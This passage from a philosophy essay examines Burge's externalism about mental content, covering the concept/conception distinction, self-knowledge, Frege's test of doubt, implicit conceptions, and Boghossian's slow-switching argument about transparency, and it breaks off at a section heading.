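Burge can describe both men by distinguishing a *concept* from a thinker's *conception*. The concept is a component of what she thinks and determines what her thought is about. Her conception is what she believes about the things the concept applies to, including how she would explain the concept if asked. The patient has the concept of arthritis, but his conception allows arthritis to occur in the thigh. The sofa doubter likewise has the concept of a sofa, but on his conception sofas may not be made for sitting.

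The history of science gives some reason to distinguish concepts from conceptions. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible, and he might well have said so in explaining what an atom is. Physicists later split the atom, and we'd naturally say they discovered that Dalton was wrong about atoms. But if his concept had simply been his conception, he would have been right about the things *he* called "atoms", and the physicists would have been talking about something else.

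On Burge's view, someone can think with a concept and explicate it badly because having a concept doesn't guarantee a correct conception of what it applies to. A thinker's explication is part of that conception, so it can be wrong in the same ways as her other beliefs.

The distinction also suggests an answer to the objection that Burge's way of attributing concepts hides how the thinker sees things. A conception is made up of beliefs, which we can report. Suppose the sofa doubter stands all evening at a party, next to three empty sofas. We can explain this by saying that he thinks sofas are fragile religious objects. In saying this, we use the ordinary word "sofa" to describe how he sees them.

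There must be some limit to how bad a conception can get before the thinker no longer has the concept. Burge puts the speaker who thinks "orangutan" is a word for a fruit drink beyond that limit. The distinction between concept and conception doesn't specify where the limit is.

Rattan develops Kent Bach's objection that understanding a concept is just possessing it into a challenge to the idea of incomplete understanding. Explicating a concept requires thinking *about* it, and a person who makes a mistake in thinking about one of her concepts must already have that concept. The challenge is to explain why the mistake should count against her understanding of it.

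This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase "incomplete understanding", but it doesn't support the explicatory requirement. If understanding a concept is just possessing it, a person who can't explicate a concept may still understand it completely.

### Knowing what one is thinking

According to Silva Filho, Donald Davidson reasoned that if Burge is right, someone who is confused about the meaning of a word is also confused about the beliefs she uses it to express. Since people often understand words only partially, they would often be wrong about what they believe. Davidson thought this would seriously compromise their authority about their own thoughts.

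Burge replies in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). According to *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), his model is Descartes's *cogito*. Nobody can think "I am now thinking" and be wrong. Burge extends this to judgments that also specify what the person is thinking, such as "I am thinking that writing requires concentration". According to the inclusion theory, such a judgment contains the thought it is about.

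Such judgments are *self-verifying*, because making them is enough to make them true. So when the patient judges that he is thinking that he has arthritis in his thigh, he is right, even though he doesn't know that arthritis occurs only in joints. His double can make a judgment in the same words and be right about a different thought. Burge concludes that a person can know what she is thinking without being able to explicate it correctly.

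This distinguishes two kinds of confusion that Davidson's worry conflates. The patient was confused about arthritis, but not about whether he was thinking that he had it.

Burge and Parent disagree on the technical question of why these judgments can't be wrong. Burge says that the thinker refers to her own thought, as if she were adding "with this very thought". Parent objects that this self-reference would attach the second-order judgment only to itself, and not to the first-order thought about arthritis, though he thinks a change of wording can avoid the problem. The argument about the patient relies on the simpler claim that judging that one is thinking something involves thinking it, and doesn't use the phrase "with this very thought".

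A more important limitation is that the argument guarantees only that a person is right about what she is thinking at that moment, not about her lasting beliefs. A woman might sincerely judge that she believes her brother is honest, and yet check for missing silverware every time he visits. She is certainly thinking that he's honest, but it isn't clear that she believes it.

So self-verifying judgments answer only part of Davidson's worry, which was about beliefs. For the rest, Burge can say that the woman's judgment about her belief gets its content from the same surroundings as the belief itself. If she is wrong about what she believes, it isn't because externalism gives her words different contents when she reports a belief and when she holds it. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* goes further and claims that considerations about self-knowledge, if anything, give us a reason to reject the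 view that content depends only on the individual.

### Concepts that nobody fully grasps

Greenberg believes people can think with concepts that no one fully grasps, although the arthritis case might suggest that somebody always has to understand a concept fully. One of his examples is Newton's work on limits. He therefore rejects the familiar picture in which competent speakers fully grasp everyday concepts, learners defer to competent speakers, and everyone defers to experts about technical matters.

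Some of his other examples do involve concepts that experts grasp, but the thinkers don't rely on those experts. Philosophy students often draw the distinction between types and tokens before they hear that anyone has named it. (The word "banana" contains three tokens of one letter type, "a".) They use the distinction to make good arguments but give muddled explanations of it. They can't be deferring to experts they have never heard of. Accepting a teacher's correct account later isn't deference either, at least in Greenberg's sense, because they weren't relying on the teacher to determine what they had been thinking.

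Historical cases go further, because there was nobody to defer to. Greenberg points out that people had arguably used the concept of continuity, as in a continuous line, since ancient Greece, but no one could explicate it rigorously until Richard Dedekind did in the late nineteenth century. Greenberg suggests that we may be in the same situation with concepts such as justice, explanation and consciousness. These concepts are harder to assess, because we have no finished explication to compare with our current attempts.

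Greenberg's *responsibility view* is meant to explain how someone's thought can involve a concept that nobody can fully explain. On this view, a thought involves a concept because the thinker is subject to that concept's standards. People are often subject to standards they can't meet. A terrible driver, for example, is still subject to the standards of good driving because he is driving. The patient may be subject to his community's standard for "arthritis" because he belongs to that community and doesn't intend to use the word in his own way. Newton may have been subject to the standards for limits because he was seeking the truth about a mathematical subject that called for that concept.

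Greenberg acknowledges that his account is more a program than a finished theory. He doesn't fully explain what makes a thinker subject to one concept's standards rather than another's. This leaves a gap in the Newton case, because several precise concepts could be close to Newton's confused explanations. Greenberg suggests that mathematical facts might help settle which one Newton was using.

One could try to explain these cases without saying that anyone used a concept they didn't fully grasp. Perhaps Newton was thinking with a placeholder, such as "whatever falls under the concept that would do this job in the correct theory", which he could have understood perfectly well. Greenberg replies that a thinker would use a placeholder only if she realized that she didn't understand the real concept, and many thinkers in these cases don't realize this. They also use the concept to give detailed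 reasons and draw detailed conclusions, which would be hard to do with an empty placeholder.

Another possibility is that we are speaking loosely when we say that the Mycenaeans of Bronze Age Greece believed that gold sinks in water, and mean only that they had some way of thinking about gold and water. Greenberg replies that any concept of gold they *fully* grasped would probably have been based on its appearance or its uses, and so wouldn't have picked out the same stuff as ours. We would then have to say that they had beliefs about particular lumps of gold, but not about gold in general.

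Greenberg admits that a determined philosopher could reinterpret any one of his examples. He thinks there are too many, from too many fields, for reinterpreting them one by one to be convincing. That seems right about the mathematical cases, where people reasoned successfully for generations with concepts they explained badly. It's less clear for his skilled musicians, who may use the concept of a key without being able to define it. Some of what they know might be skill in hearing and playing rather than thought.

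### The baseball novice

Greenberg's thinkers are mostly very good at using the concepts they can't explain, but Sanford Goldberg's baseball novice is not, since she has only one remark from her companion to go on. Goldberg argues that she gains knowledge from the remark, so she must have the thought it expresses.

Years of mostly true beliefs supported the claim that Burge's patient was thinking about arthritis. If Goldberg is right, much less is enough, as long as the thinker gets her information from a suitable source.

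The novice plausibly gains knowledge. If a man coming back from the hot dog stand asks her how far along the game is, he can learn the answer from her. This isn't conclusive, because he could also have learned it from the scoreboard, which has no thoughts. But unlike the scoreboard, the novice believes what she was told, and she has good reason to.

What she comes to know is easier to dispute. Someone who agrees with Bach could say she learned only something vaguer, about what people call this stage of the game. She would then have learned less than her companion told her, and the man with the hot dog would have learned more from her than she herself knew.

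That description could fit one afternoon at a baseball game, but it is less attractive given how much people learn in this way. A medical student hears that a patient has sepsis, and no one explains what sepsis is until a week later. She writes down what she heard, remembers it, and connects it with what she learns later. If she had only been thinking about the word, it would be hard to say when she began to have thoughts about the disease. Goldberg can say that she had them from the start and that her conception of the disease improved.

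### Did the patient have the concept?

The main objection to Burge is that he misdescribes what the patient believes. On one version, the patient had his own concept, which applied to ailments in both joints and thighs, and his belief about his thigh was true. On another, he was wrong only about a word, because he thought "arthritis" was the English name for what he had. The argument from charity is one reason to prefer such readings.

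Burge's reply relies on how the patient accepts correction. If the patient had his own, broader concept, the doctor's remark would give him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He could say, "All right, I'll call it something else, but I've still got it." The young Burge could have said something like this about "fortnight", but the patient gives up his belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

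The patient's behavior is evidence for Burge's view, but it isn't decisive. The patient might have changed concepts when the doctor corrected him. He would then ask the same question in the same words, because the doctor has taught him a new way of classifying diseases and he wants to know where the problem in his thigh fits. But then the two never disagreed, since both were right when the patient said he had arthritis in his thigh and the doctor said he couldn't have.

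Davidson thought that we understand a speaker best when we interpret him as he wants us to. Silva Filho presents this as a criticism of Burge, who interprets people in light of what others in their community mean. But Burge's patient went to a doctor to learn about his health. He presumably wanted her to take "arthritis" in the sense doctors use, and he'd be annoyed to find out that she had agreed with him only by giving the word a meaning that no one else uses.

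Relying on deference may create a different problem. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* argues, using common assumptions about dispositions and meaning, that Burge must accept that people express the same concept if they would defer to the same understanding. One could use this against the arthritis case. The patient would have accepted the other community's definition just as readily if its doctors had given it to him, and his double would have accepted ours, so perhaps they have the same concept. That would undermine the third step of the thought experiment, but it wouldn't show that either man could explicate the concept they share.

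The sofa doubter needs separate treatment because he doesn't accept correction from experts. He can still test his view by sitting on sofas. If they hold his weight, he will presumably say he was wrong about them, which suggests he was thinking about sofas all along.

Segal disagrees. He suggests asking the doubter whether a long upholstered seat whose only purpose is sitting would be a sofa. If the doubter says no, he doesn't mean *sofa* by "sofa", because his use of the word excludes ordinary sofas by definition. This is a good test, but the doubter could also say "yes, though a very unusual one". He would then be much closer to the ordinary concept, and this is the kind of doubter Burge needs.

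Segal also imagines that the doubter befriends a man from Vantong, a distant country where the word for a sofa is "navid". The friend persuades him that sofas in Vantong really are furniture. The doubter now says, in Vantong, that all navids are for sitting on, but denies in English that all sofas are. Segal thinks that unless we want to call him insane, we should say that he has two concepts, and that "navid" expresses the ordinary one. Burge could say instead that the doubter has two conceptions of the same things and hasn't realized it. Whether a rational person could be in that position is a separate question from whether she could explicate either word.

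Some critics of Burge accept more of his description. Wikforss grants that the patient has the ordinary concept and denies only that his mistake is conceptual. Silva Filho reports that Sarah Sawyer accepts externalism about concepts but thinks it doesn't depend on conceptual error or incomplete understanding, because what matters is that the things a concept applies to help determine which concept it is. Both positions allow that the patient would have given a wrong account of what his concept applies to.

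So the disputed premise is that the patient already had the ordinary concept of arthritis before the doctor corrected him. Both sides can agree about everything he said and did. If the premise is true, he was thinking with a concept he couldn't explicate by reflection, whatever we call his mistake.

If the patient doesn't have the concept of arthritis, a defender of the explicatory requirement has to say which concept he has instead, and it has to be one that he *could* explicate. This is easy for someone who thinks a fortnight is ten days, because he can explicate the concept of a ten-day period. But the patient probably couldn't explicate his broader concept of "arthritis". If we asked him whether it includes a pulled muscle, a stiff neck or a sore heel, he would probably say that he'd have to ask his doctor.

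## The view that rationality needs only first-order sensitivity to content

Burge's patient may not know whether a pulled muscle counts as arthritis, but he can still reason about his arthritis. Suppose he believes that it flares up in damp weather, and he hears on the radio that it will rain all weekend. He concludes that his hands will hurt on Saturday, so he prunes the roses today. Throughout, he thinks about his hands, the rain and the roses, and never about his beliefs.

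His reasoning is good because of the contents of his thoughts. If he had believed that his arthritis flares up in *dry* weather, the same forecast would have been a reason to leave the roses until Saturday. If he hears an hour later that the weekend will be sunny after all, he should stop expecting his hands to hurt, and presumably he will.

A thinker is sensitive to content when she forms, keeps and drops thoughts in response to the contents of her other thoughts. Perhaps rationality requires nothing more. That would explain why it seems natural to call a three-year-old sensible when she sees that her ball isn't under the bed and then looks behind the door, even though a question about her concept of a ball would baffle her.

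### From access to rational relations

Gertler, who thinks that both sides have argued too much about access, uses relations between first-order thoughts to argue for internalism. In outline, her 2015 argument goes like this:

1. What internalists and externalists really disagree about is whether factors outside a thinker matter to the rational relations between her first-order thoughts.
2. A test that Gottlob Frege devised, in a suitable version, tells us when two thoughts play different rational roles.
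3. That test never separates thoughts on the basis of external factors alone.
4. So the contents that matter to rationality depend only on what is within the thinker.

If the first step is right, an internalist can accept that the patient would describe arthritis incorrectly. Gertler thinks this step helps externalists too, because the objection that externalism is incompatible with self-knowledge is also about access.

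She had already argued in 2012 against Katalin Farkas's proposal to define the debate in terms of access. Farkas imagines twins in 1750. One has meningitis. The other lives on Twin Earth and has a disease with the same symptoms and name, but a different bacterium causes it. Nobody has discovered either bacterium yet. If Oscar and Twin Oscar have different thoughts about water, then these twins should have different thoughts about "meningitis". Yet the difference between them is inside their heads. Farkas concludes that "internal" can't mean "inside the skin", and suggests that a fact is internal to a thinker if it makes a difference to how things appear to her.

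Gertler objects that Farkas's proposal would make externalism incompatible with privileged access by definition. Most externalists think the two are compatible, and even if they're wrong, they haven't misunderstood the word "externalism". The proposal also makes it hard to state Burge's main claim, that a person's surroundings help determine how things seem to her. If everything that shapes how things seem to her counts as internal, Burge is contradicting himself.

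Gertler's 2012 paper denies that internalism is any single thesis. She could still defend internalism three years later because her argument doesn't need a general definition. The patient and his double are the same inside on anyone's definition, so we can ask whether the difference in their surroundings matters to their reasoning.

It's hard to think of an inference that would be reasonable for one of them and unreasonable for the other. An externalist could say that they have different evidence. Suppose a medical journal in each community reports that "arthritis" runs in families. The patient's journal gives him a reason to worry that his daughter will get arthritis, and the double's journal gives him an equally good reason to worry about a broader group of ailments. The difference in content affects the premise and the conclusion in the same way, so it doesn't change the quality of the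 inference. It would matter only if someone combined a premise about one disease with a premise about the other, as might happen in slow switching.

### Two claims about doubt

Frege noticed that an astronomer could learn something from hearing that the morning star is the evening star, but not from hearing that the morning star is the morning star, although both names refer to Venus. He concluded that the two thoughts differ in what Gertler calls *cognitive value*. The test for such differences, *differential dubitability*, is whether a rational thinker could accept one thought while doubting the other.

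Two separate claims can go with this test:

- *Doubt shows difference.* If a rational thinker could accept one thought while doubting another, the thoughts differ in content.
- *No difference without doubt.* Two thoughts differ in content only if a rational thinker could accept one while doubting the other.

The claim that contents differ whenever a thinker's credence in them (her degree of confidence) could differ is not equivalent to the claim that they differ only when her credence could. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gertler's principle distinguishes contents only when the thinker's credence in them could differ. Gertler is therefore committed to the second claim, and her case for internalism depends on it.

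The patient's beliefs before his appointment illustrate the other claim. He was certain that arthritis is arthritis, but he doubted that arthritis is a joint disease because he thought he had it in his thigh. If he was rational, and if being certain of one thought while doubting another shows that their contents differ, then *arthritis* and *joint disease* are different concepts. Nobody would dispute that, since not every joint disease is arthritis. But he could equally well have doubted the dictionary's full definition, so by the same reasoning the concept of arthritis also differs from the concept the definition expresses.

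His doctor has no such doubts, but the two thoughts can still differ in content for her, because the test concerns doubts that a rational person *could* have. If a good journal reported a case of arthritis in muscle tissue, she might come to have them.

So far, Burge and Gertler can agree. The result helps Burge explain how someone can have the concept of arthritis while rejecting its definition.

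The claim that there is no difference without doubt needs repair, because it treats some different thoughts as the same. No rational person doubts that arthritis is arthritis or that sofas are sofas, so nobody could rationally accept one of these thoughts while doubting the other. Yet the first is about a disease and the second is about furniture. Frege saw the problem and set aside thoughts that anyone who grasps them must immediately accept. Textor (2018), in *Frege's recognition criterion for thoughts and its problems*, argues that Frege's criterion gives wrong results without such provisos, but that adding them makes it useless for Frege's purposes.

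One way to repair the claim is to compare concepts instead of whole thoughts. Two concepts differ only if replacing one with the other in *some* thought could change a rational thinker's credence. Replacing *arthritis* with *sofa* in "my arthritis is worse today" would certainly change it.

A more general problem is deciding whose doubts to count. Confused people can doubt almost anything, so if we count everyone's doubts, hardly any two sentences will have the same content. But if we count only the doubts of people who already know which sentences have the same content, we can't learn anything from the test. Speaks (2020) argues in *Individuating Fregean sense* that it is surprisingly difficult to find an interpretation of Frege's criterion that implies anything substantial about when contents are the same or different.

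One can also deny that two thoughts must differ in content if someone can believe one while doubting the other. In *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, Williamson observes that reports of what people know and believe seem sensitive to the differences that interested Frege, but that developments in semantics may show they are less sensitive than they seem. If so, perhaps the man who is confused about Paderewski believes and disbelieves the same thing, because he has two ways of thinking about it and hasn't connected them.

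Gertler could answer that those two ways of thinking are what she means by cognitive values, and that they matter to his rationality however we report his beliefs. This seems right, but it limits what her argument can establish, because an externalist could accept internalism about cognitive values and remain an externalist about what people believe, much as Loar combined two kinds of content.

### Whose doubts count?

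Burge also relies on differential dubitability, but he can accept it only with qualification. Gertler discusses a modified version of the test, which she traces to him. The index to Goldberg's collection links her discussion to deference and to *indexicality*, the way words like "here" and "now" refer to different things in different contexts.

Segal's version of the sofa doubter shows why Burge's view needs to be modified. The doubter accepts that all navids are for sitting on, but doubts that all sofas are. If accepting one claim while doubting the other shows that the concepts differ, he has two concepts. But on Burge's view he should have only one, since "navid" and "sofa" mean the same thing.

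An externalist could deal with this by counting only the doubts of people who *fully understand* both thoughts. Anyone who fully understood the two words would know that navids are sofas, so the doubter's wouldn't count.

This version of the test also allows the patient and his double to have different concepts. A doctor who fully understands how both communities use "arthritis" can be sure that the ailment in the patient's thigh is "arthritis" in the other community's sense but not in ours. So a rational person could accept one thought while doubting the other, although neither the patient nor his double could. An externalist can therefore agree that concepts differ only where such doubt is possible. This claim supports internalism only if the doubts that count are those the thinker himself could have, given what he understands.

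Restricting the test to people with full understanding has awkward results. The patient doesn't fully understand arthritis, so his doubts no longer help to show that the concept of arthritis differs from its definition. Burge would need someone who fully understands a concept and still doubts its definition, as the sofa doubter is supposed to. But if the sofa doubter fully understands "sofa" and has learned "navid" just as well, it's hard to see why his doubts about whether they are the same shouldn't count as evidence that he has two concepts after all.

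The restriction also removes one of the main reasons for using the test. Frege's distinction explains how a rational person can accept one thing and doubt another without contradicting herself. Under the restricted test, the sofa doubter believes and doubts the same content, so content can't explain why he is still rational. Burge can say that the doubter has two conceptions of sofas. An internalist will reply that the conceptions then explain what content was supposed to explain.

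Internalists need to explain how the patient and his double can be talking about different diseases if they have the same concept, and why each defers to his own doctor when corrected.

Indexicality can help here. If a woman in Leeds and a man in Lima both think "it's raining here", they are thinking about different cities in the same way. Similarly, the patient and his double might both be thinking of the disease that doctors around here call "arthritis". They would share a cognitive value, and their surroundings would determine which disease each had in mind. Their willingness to accept correction would be part of what they share.

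Burge argued in *Other Bodies* (1982) that a word like "water" works differently from "here". If Oscar flies to Twin Earth, "here" refers to Twin Earth as soon as he lands. But if he points at a lake of XYZ and says "that's water", he is wrong. An internalist can reply that Oscar is thinking of the liquid he grew up with, wherever he is now. That explains Oscar's mistake, and a similar reply might work for the sofa doubter, who can think of sofas as things like the ones he has seen in living rooms. This kind of reply is less helpful for Newton, who had no experts to rely on and couldn't point to a sample of a limit.

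Gertler and Burge agree that rational thought does not require explication. The patient's rationality depends on his inferences and possible doubts, and neither requires him to explain what arthritis is. Gertler and Burge disagree about whether a complete account of his reasoning has to mention anything outside him.

### Explaining a thinker's reasoning

Åsa Wikforss also thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to access. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summary of *The Insignificance of Transparency*, she argues that internalists and externalists fundamentally disagree about whether the need to explain a thinker's reasoning and actions is the *only* thing that determines how we should distinguish contents. Internalists say it is, and externalists say it isn't. She doesn't think the fundamental disagreement is about whether a thinker can always tell when two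 of her contents are the same.

Gertler asks what makes reasoning rational, while Wikforss asks what explains it. The answers usually coincide, but they can differ when people reason badly. Suppose a gambler has seen the roulette ball land on black five times in a row and bets on red because he thinks red is due. This belief explains his bet, although the five blacks gave him no good reason to hold it. Wikforss's approach makes clear why the belief has the content it does. Gertler would presumably have to appeal to the better inferences the gambler makes with the same concepts, such as inferring that he has lost when the ball lands on black a sixth time.

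Wikforss's formulation also makes it easier to see that an externalist like Burge can agree that a person's thoughts must help explain what she does. But he can insist that content has other roles, such as determining what would make a thought true and allowing the patient and his doctor to disagree about the same disease. An internalist then has to explain truth and disagreement another way, perhaps by appealing to reference.

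Sanford Goldberg raises a different question about cognitive value, which is whether the test of doubt depends on access. It's natural to think it does, because if a rational woman believes one thing and doubts another, it seems that she must be able to tell that they are two things. Otherwise, for all she can tell, she doubts the very thing she believes. Whiting, in *Fregean Sense and Anti Individualism*, reports Jessica Brown's related claim that Frege's approach assumes both that people can always realize, without investigating the world, when two of their thoughts have the same content, and a conception of rationality on which rational people don't hold obviously contradictory beliefs.

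If the test required thinkers to compare the contents of their own thoughts, Gertler's argument would bring back the question of access that it was supposed to set aside. Goldberg argues that the test doesn't require this, at least if externalism is true. A rational person can then believe one thing and doubt another even if the difference in cognitive value isn't transparent to her.

The example of the baseball novice suggests how this could happen. She believes her companion, who tells her that it is the top of the ninth inning. A man in the row behind says that it is the first half of the ninth, but she doubts him because he has been making things up all afternoon. Her attitudes are sensible because she has a good reason for each. She doesn't know whether the two remarks mean the same thing, and she doesn't have to settle that before deciding whom to believe.

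This helps anyone who thinks that first-order sensitivity is enough for rationality. It may help Burge even more, since it suggests that he can use some version of the test without claiming that thinkers can recognize every difference in cognitive value. Gertler can't use the argument as it stands, because it assumes externalism. But she can make a similar point about the novice, whose attitudes depend on her reasons for believing each speaker and not on a judgment about her own concepts.

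### Implicit conceptions

If people can think well with concepts they can't explain, something must be guiding them. Newton can't have been guided by a definition of a limit, because he didn't have a satisfactory one.

Christopher Peacocke, in *Implicit Conceptions, Understanding and Rationality* (1998), proposes that such a thinker has an *implicit conception*, a psychological state that represents what it takes for something to fall under a concept. This state influences her judgments about particular cases, whether or not she can put it into words.

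For limits, the relevant condition is one that mathematicians worked out in the nineteenth century. A series has the limit *L* if, for any margin of error, however small, the running total eventually comes within that margin of *L* and stays there. In symbols, where *s*ₙ is the running total after *n* terms:

for every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that |*s*ₙ − *L*| < ε for all *n* > *N*.

The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has the limit 1. Its total after *n* terms is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which falls short of 1 by 1/2ⁿ. For a margin of one thousandth, ten terms are enough, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024. However small the margin, some number of terms will bring the total within it, and adding more will only bring the total closer to 1. The number 0.99 does not meet this condition, because the total passes it at the seventh term, reaching about 0.992, and then keeps moving away from it toward 1.

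On Peacocke's account, a mathematician could have an implicit conception with roughly this content long before anyone wrote it down. This conception would explain why he judged one series after another correctly, and why he found some arguments about limits convincing and others suspicious. His judgments would be rational because they drew on an understanding he had, even though his attempts to state it were confused.

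Peacocke also uses implicit conceptions to explain how people discover general principles about their own concepts. For example, a woman who has never studied logic might wonder when a statement of the form "A or B" is true. She can imagine that A is true and B is false, ask herself what she would say about "A or B", and do the same for the other three combinations of truth values. She has then worked out a general rule she had never considered, using her own reactions as evidence.

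An implicit conception can sometimes give a thinker explicatory access if she considers enough imaginary cases. But she was already using "or" rationally before she considered them. If Peacocke is right, a successful explication articulates an understanding that was already guiding her.

Burge responded in *Concepts, Conceptions, Reflective Understanding* (2003). His distinction between concepts and conceptions applies to implicit conceptions too. If a person can have a concept while her explicit conception of it is mistaken, it isn't clear why her implicit conception must be correct. Burge's patient applied "arthritis" to the pain in his thigh without hesitation, so any implicit conception guiding him was presumably too broad as well.

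The history of mathematics also provides some evidence that implicit conceptions and concepts can differ. Leibniz thought that the infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … summed to 1/2. The running total of this series alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so it has no limit by the modern definition. If an implicit conception led Leibniz to his answer, its content wasn't the modern definition.

Peacocke could reply that Leibniz's theorizing misled him here. Leibniz argued that since the total is equally often 1 and 0, we should take the average. Similarly, a native speaker who has read a bad grammar book may "correct" a sentence that sounded fine to her. The reply is reasonable in Leibniz's case, but if we can attribute every wrong answer to bad theorizing, we'll have trouble finding out what anyone's implicit conception is.

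Peacocke's account seems more plausible for limits and for "or" than for arthritis. Someone with enough mathematical talent might work out the definition of a limit from her own judgments about examples, but nobody could work out in this way which tissues a disease affects.

### Responding to content or to symbols

One might doubt that thinkers respond to content at all. Jerry Fodor held that thoughts are sentences in a *language of thought*, a system of symbols in the brain, and that thinking consists of operations on these symbols. The operations depend only on the symbols' form, roughly as a lock responds to the shape of a key.

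Suppose the patient's brain contains two symbol strings, one meaning "if it rains, my hands will hurt" and the other "it will rain". A simple mechanism could detect any pair of strings with the forms "if A, then B" and "A", and produce a copy of B. The patient would then come to believe that his hands will hurt. The mechanism would do the same if strings with those forms were about something else. Has he responded to the content of his thoughts, or only to the shapes of the symbols?

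Fodor thought that reasoning could be both mechanical and rational. Whenever "if A, then B" and "A" are true, "B" is true as well, whatever A and B are about. So a mechanism that responds only to form can still lead from truths to truths, which helps to explain how a physical object like a brain could reason.

Smithies, in *The Rationality of Deductive Inference*, asks whether Fodor's hypothesis can explain what makes it rational to form beliefs by deduction, or only what causes people to form them. A pocket calculator illustrates the difference. Its wiring explains why it displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5. If the manufacturer had wired it to display 13, the wiring would have explained that answer just as well. To explain why 12 is the right answer, we have to talk about numbers. Smithies also asks what role consciousness plays in making deduction rational, which a description of symbol-processing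 leaves open.

In his Chinese room argument (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and copy out other characters in reply. The answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent. But he doesn't understand a word, and Searle concludes that manipulating symbols according to their form is never enough for understanding.

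If Searle is right, a system's outputs could fit the contents of its inputs perfectly without the system being sensitive to content. Some critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Others point out that the man has no way to connect the character for rain with rain, whereas Burge's patient can look out of the window, and what he sees will change his mind about the roses. Searle answered that a camera would only give the man more symbols to process, but externalists have some reason to reject this, because they think connections with the world help give symbols their contents.

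It is hard to settle whether a thinker responds to form or to content by finding cases where the same form has different contents, because Fodor can suppose that she has two symbols in her head whenever she treats two contents differently. For example, a person who keeps her savings in a bank, and knows that a river's bank is muddy, doesn't conclude that her savings are somewhere muddy. She seems to be responding to what "bank" means and not to its spelling, but Fodor can say that her language of thought has two symbols where English has one word.

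This is a problem for Burge, because on his view the patient and his double could have the same symbols in their heads with different contents. If we could swap the contents and leave the symbols alone, both men would reason just as before. An internalist can argue that rationality requires us to respond to the logical relations between our thoughts, but that we can only be expected to respond to what can affect our thinking. The internalist can add that contents of Burge's kind do not affect it.

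Burge's best answer may be to consider the men's behavior over a longer period. The patient drops his belief about his thigh when his doctor corrects him, while his double would have kept his. The way his community uses the word eventually leads each man to think what he ought to think about the disease it names. That looks like a kind of sensitivity to content, although neither man could exercise it by reflecting alone.

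Symbols are a problem for internalists as well. Gorse and furze are the same yellow-flowered shrub. A woman who knows both words but doesn't know this can be certain that gorse is gorse and doubt that furze is gorse. According to the test of doubt, she has two concepts. If she learned about gorse from a field guide and furze from Thomas Hardy's novels, perhaps she has two concepts because she thinks of them differently. But if she learned both words from the same list of yellow-flowered shrubs, she could still reasonably wonder whether they were the same plant, and it would be hard to find any difference between her two concepts except their symbols.

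Some internalists accept this and identify ways of thinking with mental representations, such as "mental files" that collect a person's information about an object. Murez argues in *The transparency of mental vehicles* that this view threatens the idea that people can tell by introspection whether they are thinking of something in the same way twice. He thinks the threat can be answered without giving up that idea entirely. But if ways of thinking are mental files, cognitive scientists may have to find out how many files the woman has for her yellow shrub, and her own doubts would be only part of their evidence.

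## Must a rational thinker know when two thoughts share a content?

The woman who learned "gorse" and "furze" from the same list may not be able to tell by reflection whether she has one concept or two. This seems harmless, but some philosophers think a rational person must always be able to tell whether two of her thoughts have the same content, even if she can't explain that content.

Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, calls this *transparency* and divides it into two claims:

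- *Transparency of sameness.* If two of a person's thoughts have the same content, she can know this without investigating the world.
- *Transparency of difference.* If two of her thoughts have different contents, she can know this without investigating the world.

Transparency is less demanding than explication. A clerk who knows no Hungarian can see that two Hungarian forms have the same heading. Similarly, if the baseball novice thinks that innings are long and then that innings are dull, she can presumably tell that she has thought about innings twice. So someone could give up the explicatory requirement and still insist on transparency.

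There is also a better reason to insist on it, which is that valid inference depends on sameness of content. Take an argument with this form:

1. Whatever is F is G.
2. *a* is F.
3. So *a* is G.

The argument is valid only if "F" has the same content both times. Otherwise it *equivocates*, as an old joke does with the word "nothing": nothing is better than lasting happiness, and a ham sandwich is better than nothing, so a ham sandwich is better than lasting happiness.

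Anyone can find the fault in the joke by thinking about it. But suppose a concept could change in the middle of an argument without the thinker being able to notice. Burge's patient reasons from damp weather to sore hands without ever thinking about his thoughts, and he relies on his concepts staying the same. If they change, his reasoning could be bad even though it seems fine to him.

### Taking two concepts for one

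Burge's idea of slow switching illustrates this possibility. Suppose Peter, an opera fan, is moved to Twin Earth while he sleeps. Everything there looks the same, so he doesn't notice. At first he still means H2O by "water". But externalists generally agree that if he stays long enough, some of his "water" thoughts will be about XYZ, the liquid he now drinks and washes in.

*Content and Self-Knowledge*, an early paper by Boghossian, distinguishes two possibilities for Peter's old concept. The new concept might replace it, or Peter might end up with both, in which case he can mix them up.

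Boghossian developed his best-known argument from this possibility in *The Transparency of Mental Content* (1994). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*, Peter remembers seeing Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo, before the switch. Yesterday, on Twin Earth, he heard Pavarotti's double sing. He reasons as follows, with the contents added in parentheses:

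1. Pavarotti *(the man on Earth)* once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti *(the man on Twin Earth)*.
3. So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The concept changes between lines 1 and 2. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false, because yesterday's singer has never been to Earth. (He may have swum in Twin Earth's copy of the lake.)

Peter can go over the argument as often as he likes without finding anything wrong. He finds the same name in both premises, and it brings to mind the same face and voice. He can also judge what he is thinking in each premise, and because such judgments are self-verifying, he'll be right each time. But he can make both judgments without comparing the contents of the two thoughts. If he asks himself whether the Pavarotti who swam is the Pavarotti he heard, he'll say "of course".

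The concept of water can change in the same way:

1. Whoever floats on water *(XYZ)* gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water *(H2O)*.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

This time the conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian argues that Peter can't even deliberately consider whether the two liquids are the same. He has a concept of each, but he doesn't know that he has two concepts. If he somehow had the thought that XYZ-water is H2O-water, he would take himself to be thinking that water is water.

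In *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, Boghossian (2014) is more concerned with general terms like "water" than with names like "Pavarotti". He argues that an externalist could deal with names fairly easily. We already ignore some conflicting beliefs when we judge people's rationality. For example, a woman might think that the apple in front of her is wholesome and that the apple in the mirror isn't, without realizing that they are the same apple. We could ignore conflicts that involve names too, but if we also ignored conflicts that involve general terms, almost nothing would be left to judge.

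### Taking one concept for two

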